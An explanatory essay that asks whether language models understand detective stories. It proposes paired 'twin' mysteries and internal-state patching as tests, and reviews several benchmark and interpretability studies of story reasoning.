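*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that holds sensible typed conversations without thinking. Its programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side replies sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and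 types the fourth sentence from one of them. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

A similar machine could name culprits. Its builders would list every possible mystery up to the word that names the culprit, and clever readers would write the name beside each one. The machine would only have to find the matching text. If looking up an answer isn't understanding, then it is possible to succeed without understanding.

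Block's argument is also an objection to defining understanding by how a prediction responds to the clues. If an editor changes the porter's remark about the train, the machine finds a different entry and names the niece instead of the doctor. It would pass every such test. If Block is right, understanding also depends on how the system produces its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

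Block needs only a finite list, and he grants that it would be very long. At 3 bits per token, the figure assumed earlier for a novel, there are roughly 2<sup>600</sup> plausible texts of 200 tokens, or about 10<sup>180</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For novels of 100,000 tokens, the number of plausible texts has about 90,000 digits.

No real model can work this way on unfamiliar mysteries. To name the culprit in them regularly, it has to use something that many mysteries have in common. So Sutskever's claim may still hold in a practical form, in which no model that anyone could build would succeed without understanding. But mysteries also share genre conventions, which a model can store in very little space, and it takes an experiment to rule out that the model is relying on those.

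### A mystery and its twin

The experiment needs a story in which a small change to the evidence makes somebody else guilty. Here is a mystery of about 150 words that stops just before the culprit's name:

> Old Mr Garrick invited the three people named in his will to tea. Lowe, his gentle secretary, brought the sugar. Pike, a nephew with gambling debts, brought the milk. Dunn, a neighbour who had quarrelled with him at Christmas, brought a cake. Before tea, nobody touched what another had brought.
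>
> Garrick set out the cups himself and poured for everyone from one pot. He grumbled about the rain, waved away the milk and the cake, and asked Dunn about the roses. The guests were keeping Lent and took only plain tea.
>
> By six o'clock Garrick was dead. The doctor was certain that he had swallowed the poison at tea. The guests were perfectly well.
>
> Pike began to shout about lawyers. Dunn stared at the carpet. Lowe fetched everyone a glass of water.
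>
> Inspector Hale read through her notes and closed the book. "One of you poisoned him," she said. "It was

The answer is Lowe. The guests drank the same tea and came to no harm, so the poison was in the sugar, the milk or the cake. Garrick refused the milk and the cake, which leaves the sugar.

The twin changes one word, so that Garrick now waves away "the sugar and the cake". This means the poison was in the milk and Pike is guilty. Another version leaves out the refusal. A third keeps the original evidence but swaps the names Lowe and Pike throughout, so Pike is the gentle secretary who brought the sugar.

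Suppose three readers try all four versions. One uses only the clues. Another follows a convention of the genre and names the most harmless-looking suspect. The third has memorised who the culprit is in the original and always gives that answer.

| Reader | Original | Twin | Without the clue | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue user | Lowe | Pike | No favourite | Pike |
| Convention follower | Lowe | Lowe | Lowe | Pike |
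| Memoriser | Lowe | Lowe | Lowe | Lowe |

The memoriser, the convention follower and the clue user all name the right culprit in the original, so a correct answer there doesn't distinguish them. Only the clue user is also right about the twin. Exchanging the names, as Gupta did in WHODUNIT, can reveal a memoriser but not a convention follower. Even a memoriser that recognised the plot despite the new names would get the twin wrong.

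Experimenters should therefore count a success only when a model names the right culprit in both stories of a pair. A model that ignores the changed word gives both stories the same answer, so it can get half the stories right but never a whole pair. Random guessing among three suspects gets a pair right one time in nine, and ten pairs in a row about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

A program could still pass by naming whoever brought the item mentioned only once, which is the sugar in the original and the milk in the twin. It would match the clue user in all four columns without any information about what poison is. To catch it, the experimenters could have the doctor say that Garrick swallowed the poison at lunch. What he refused at tea would then be irrelevant, so changing "milk" to "sugar" should not affect the clue user's answer, but the program would still switch from Lowe to Pike.

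Even then, a single pair shows only that a model can handle one kind of evidence. A convincing test would need many pairs with different kinds of clue, such as a timetable, a missing key or a lie about the weather. It would also need stories that no model has trained on, and later models will probably train on any pair that is published.

### Why probabilities are better than names

A capable reader may use clues and conventions together, as the optimal predictor does, and still name the wrong suspect in the twin. Suppose a model gives Lowe a probability of 0.8 and Pike 0.1 in the original, and Lowe 0.5 and Pike 0.4 in the twin. It names Lowe both times, as the convention follower does. But its odds of Lowe over Pike have fallen from 8 to 1 to 1.25 to 1, so the changed word has shifted its prediction considerably.

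Comparing the odds also removes the influence of conventions. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of Lowe over Pike are the odds set by conventions multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The conventions are the same in both twins, so they cancel when we divide one twin's odds by the other's. In this example, 8 divided by 1.25 is 6.4, or about 2.7 bits. For a model that follows only conventions, the result is 1, or 0 bits, however much it favours Lowe. The conventions cancel fully only if the changed word has no conventional meaning of its own. They would not if, for example, murderers in fiction tended to poison the milk.

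Experimenters should also take these readings at several points in the story. At each point before the revealing word, they could pause the text, add a fixed phrase such as "The poisoner was", record the probability of each name, and remove the phrase before continuing. The phrase reveals that there is a poisoner, but it does so equally in both twins.

The two stories are identical up to the word "milk" or "sugar", so any model's probabilities must be identical until then. The difference between the probabilities may be small just after that word, because Garrick is still alive and refusing milk looks like a matter of taste. It should grow once the doctor and the healthy guests have made the refusal matter. If the difference appeared only after Inspector Hale had explained that Garrick took no milk, the model would have relied on her explanation instead of working from the clues.

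Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. He seems to be a genius, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Similarly, a model that names Sheppard at the end of Poirot's explanation may owe its success to Poirot's reasoning.

In a novel, the readings could come after each important clue, before the suspects gather, before the explanation and just before the name. They could show that a clue in chapter four moved the model's prediction toward the culprit and that a false trail in chapter nine moved it away again. A single reading on the last page could not distinguish this model from one whose prediction was never affected by the clue.

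A model's stated reasons may not show how it chose the culprit, though asking for them would be easier. Salimi and colleagues, who analysed models' written reasoning about mysteries and other puzzles, treat that reasoning as output, not as a faithful record of the model's internal computation. A model could name Lowe because secretaries in such stories are often guilty, then cite the sugar only when asked to justify its answer.

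### Asking models to pick out the evidence

The *WORTH Benchmark*, a pilot study from October 2026 by Bo Zou and Chao Xu, requires models to select their evidence as well as name the guilty. It uses two original Chinese mysteries, of 120 and 134 numbered sentences. Before writing the text, the author decided which sentences would carry the solution. A model reads the whole story, selects up to 12 sentences in the first mystery or 20 in the second, and names the characters who took part in the killing. Each story has three guilty characters, among six candidates in the first and nine in the second.

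Six models attempted the first story and eight attempted the second, five times each. The designers could score 67 of the 70 attempts. Models that found more of the evidence did not always name more of the guilty characters. In the first story, GPT-5.6 Sol selected the most key sentences, an average of 3.4 out of 12, but named the fewest guilty characters, an average of 0.8 out of three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the fewest key sentences, 2.2, but named the most guilty characters, 1.6, without accusing anyone innocent.

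In one attempt at the second story, Kimi K3 found ten key sentences, the most of any attempt, but accused five innocent people and none of the guilty ones. In the highest-scoring attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol found only five key sentences but accused two of the three guilty characters and nobody else.

The designers also compared two adjacent sentences in the second story, one casting suspicion on a character and the other giving that character an alibi. Models selected the first in 25 of 37 scorable attempts and the second in none. Ignoring an alibi would be a serious weakness in a detective, who has to rule people out, but this one covers the character only "most of the time", so there may have been some reason not to select it.

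The most common mistake in the second story is harder to interpret. In 31 of the 37 attempts, models accused the same three innocent people, which the designers connect with the author's false trail. But two of the three, the narrator's father and Director Huang, are guilty in the first story. The second story retells that earlier death, and its question is only who took part in "the homicide". Some models discussed both cases and may have been right about the earlier death but unsure which one the question was about.

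One clue in the second story comes closest to showing that models used the clues they selected. Geng Baishun limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. People normally put a crutch on the other side, and the author meant readers to realise that Geng is faking the limp. Models selected this clue in six attempts and correctly named Geng as the culprit in all six. But they submitted the clues and the name together, so they may have suspected him first and then looked for evidence.

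Selecting a sentence is therefore weaker evidence than responding to a change in it. The designers plan to alter key evidence so that the answer changes, which is essentially the twin-story test. They have not yet run this experiment or published scores for human players.

### Finding facts that don't fit

To break an alibi, a reader has to notice that something late in a story conflicts with something early. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this skill by inserting plot holes into short stories. They had a language model extract facts from a story's first act and rewrite the story with one of those facts reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the ending contradicted the beginning. People checked about 300 of these altered stories and accepted 207. Adding 207 unaltered stories made a test set of 414,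 with an average length of 731 words.

Most models available in early 2025 had difficulty deciding whether a story contained a plot hole. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 per cent, GPT-4o 64 per cent and OpenAI's o1 up to 71 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 per cent, the same as nine undergraduates studying English, who judged a sample of 50 stories.

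A model could flag a story as odd without identifying the error, for example because the rewritten passages might sound more like a language model's writing than the rest of the story does. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also scored whether models could point to a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicts. On this measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 and the students 0.68, compared with 0.50 for always answering that there was no error. A program that only looked for pairs of contradictory sentences scored 0.04, because many statements that conflict in isolation make sense in the story.

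Models did poorly on longer stories. On 200 stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model correctly judged whether there was an error 61 per cent of the time. When it also had to locate the error, it scored 0.53, barely more than the 0.51 it would have scored by always answering that there was no error. Newer models may do much better, but these stories were less than 4 per cent as long as a 75,000-word novel.

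Many contradictions in mysteries are lies told by characters, a difficulty that these stories mostly lack. Models in the experiment sometimes reported a plot hole when a character was only bluffing. A model that made the same mistake in a detective novel would treat the doctor's false alibi as the author's error.

The method could also help produce twin stories. Before joining the two halves, Ahuja and colleagues already have a complete second story, rewritten to follow from the reversed fact. If that fact were a decisive clue, and the rewriting made a different suspect guilty, the second story would be a twin of the original. People would have to check the results, since those who checked the simpler alterations rejected about three in ten.

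### Changing what the network has recorded

A model can pass all these tests for reasons its answers don't reveal, a possibility Block raised. Researchers can look for the inference itself in an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this for stories about what people believe.

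In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3 70B what Bob or Carla believed a container held. They gave it pairs of related stories, copied part of the model's internal state from one story into the other, and recorded how the answer changed. They used 80 cases that the model normally answered correctly.

In one of these experiments, the right answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink mentioned. The paired story introduced the characters in the opposite order and used new drinks, so the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the network's state at the last token before the answer from the paired story into the original. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", as one would expect if the answer itself had been copied.

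When Prakash and colleagues copied it from a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the model answered "beer". Beer was the first drink in the original story, but it was the wrong answer to both stories, and the paired story didn't mention it. They infer that those layers hold a pointer to the first drink in the story, and that later layers use that pointer to fetch the word.

In another test, Bob can't see what Carla is doing, so the right answer to a question about his beliefs may be "unknown". The researchers took the model's internal state for the sentence about who can see whom, and replaced it with the state from a story in which Bob could see Carla. The model then named the drink. Its answer therefore depended on something like a record of who had seen what, as a correct answer should.

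This is much better evidence of how a model reaches an answer than a test score is. The researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict a specific wrong answer, then made the model give it. They found similar mechanisms in two other models. But the stories follow a template and state almost everything the reader needs. Keeping track of which drink belongs to whom is also far simpler than working out from a refusal of milk that the secretary is guilty.

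### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can also predict the next step well with a confused picture of the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. Every move is legal until a column fills up, so if each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

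They then trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the models predicted each turn of the route. Almost 100 per cent of the predicted turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. A simple program could also read the taxi's location from the models' internal states more than 90 per cent of the time.

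To test whether the models had learned the street map, as they appeared to have, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of different routes that led to the same junction, with the same destination ahead. A model with a coherent map should allow the same onward routes in both cases. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 or less, and one trained on random journeys scored 0.50. The map that the researchers reconstructed from that last model's routes contained impossible streets that crossed over others.

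The faults mattered when something unexpected happened. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The model trained on random journeys coped much better, so more varied training evidently helped.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different clues as equivalent when they left the same seating arrangements possible. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are old now, but the method still applies. A model's perfect score on the puzzles doesn't guarantee that it has a consistent picture of the possibilities.

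These findings don't contradict those of Prakash and colleagues, who studied how a model answers simple questions that it gets right. But they do show that finding a record of the culprit inside a network isn't enough to establish that the model used the clues. The taxi's location could also be read from models whose maps made no sense.

### An experiment on Lowe and Pike

A similar study of how a model names a culprit could begin with the two versions of the Garrick story. Researchers would run the model on both, copy its internal state from the run on the twin into the run on the original, and see whether the answer changed from Lowe to Pike. By copying the state for one layer and one part of the text at a time, they might find where the model uses the refusal of milk to draw a conclusion about the sugar, and where it uses that conclusion to produce a name.

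As in the experiment with the drinks, the best evidence would be an answer that neither story normally produces. Suppose the researchers rewrite the twin with new names, so that Vane brings the sugar, Reed brings the milk and Moss brings the cake. Reed is then guilty. If they copy a late state from this twin into the original and the model answers "Reed", they have probably copied only the name. If they copy an earlier state and it answers "Pike", they have copied something like "whoever brought the milk", and the model has applied it to the original's characters. A model that just picked the gentlest character would not be expected to answer "Pike".

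The altered conclusion should also affect the rest of the story. When the model continues the text, Inspector Hale should explain that the poison was in the milk. If she accuses Pike but then talks about the sugar, the researchers have changed the culprit's name without changing the solution.

The study would then need to check whether the model's picture of the case is coherent. If Garrick asked for "nothing but sugar" instead of waving away the milk and the cake, the model should give the same probabilities, because the evidence is equivalent. A late surprise could serve as a detour. If a maid reveals that Lowe and Pike swapped errands that morning, then Pike brought the sugar, and the original evidence points to him.

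To be relevant to Sutskever's claim, the experiment would have to use a base model that names the culprit in a single pass. The model would also have to get both twins right reliably, or there would be no successful inference to trace. Researchers could start with stories as short as this one, then move the clue and the name further apart until the model begins to fail.
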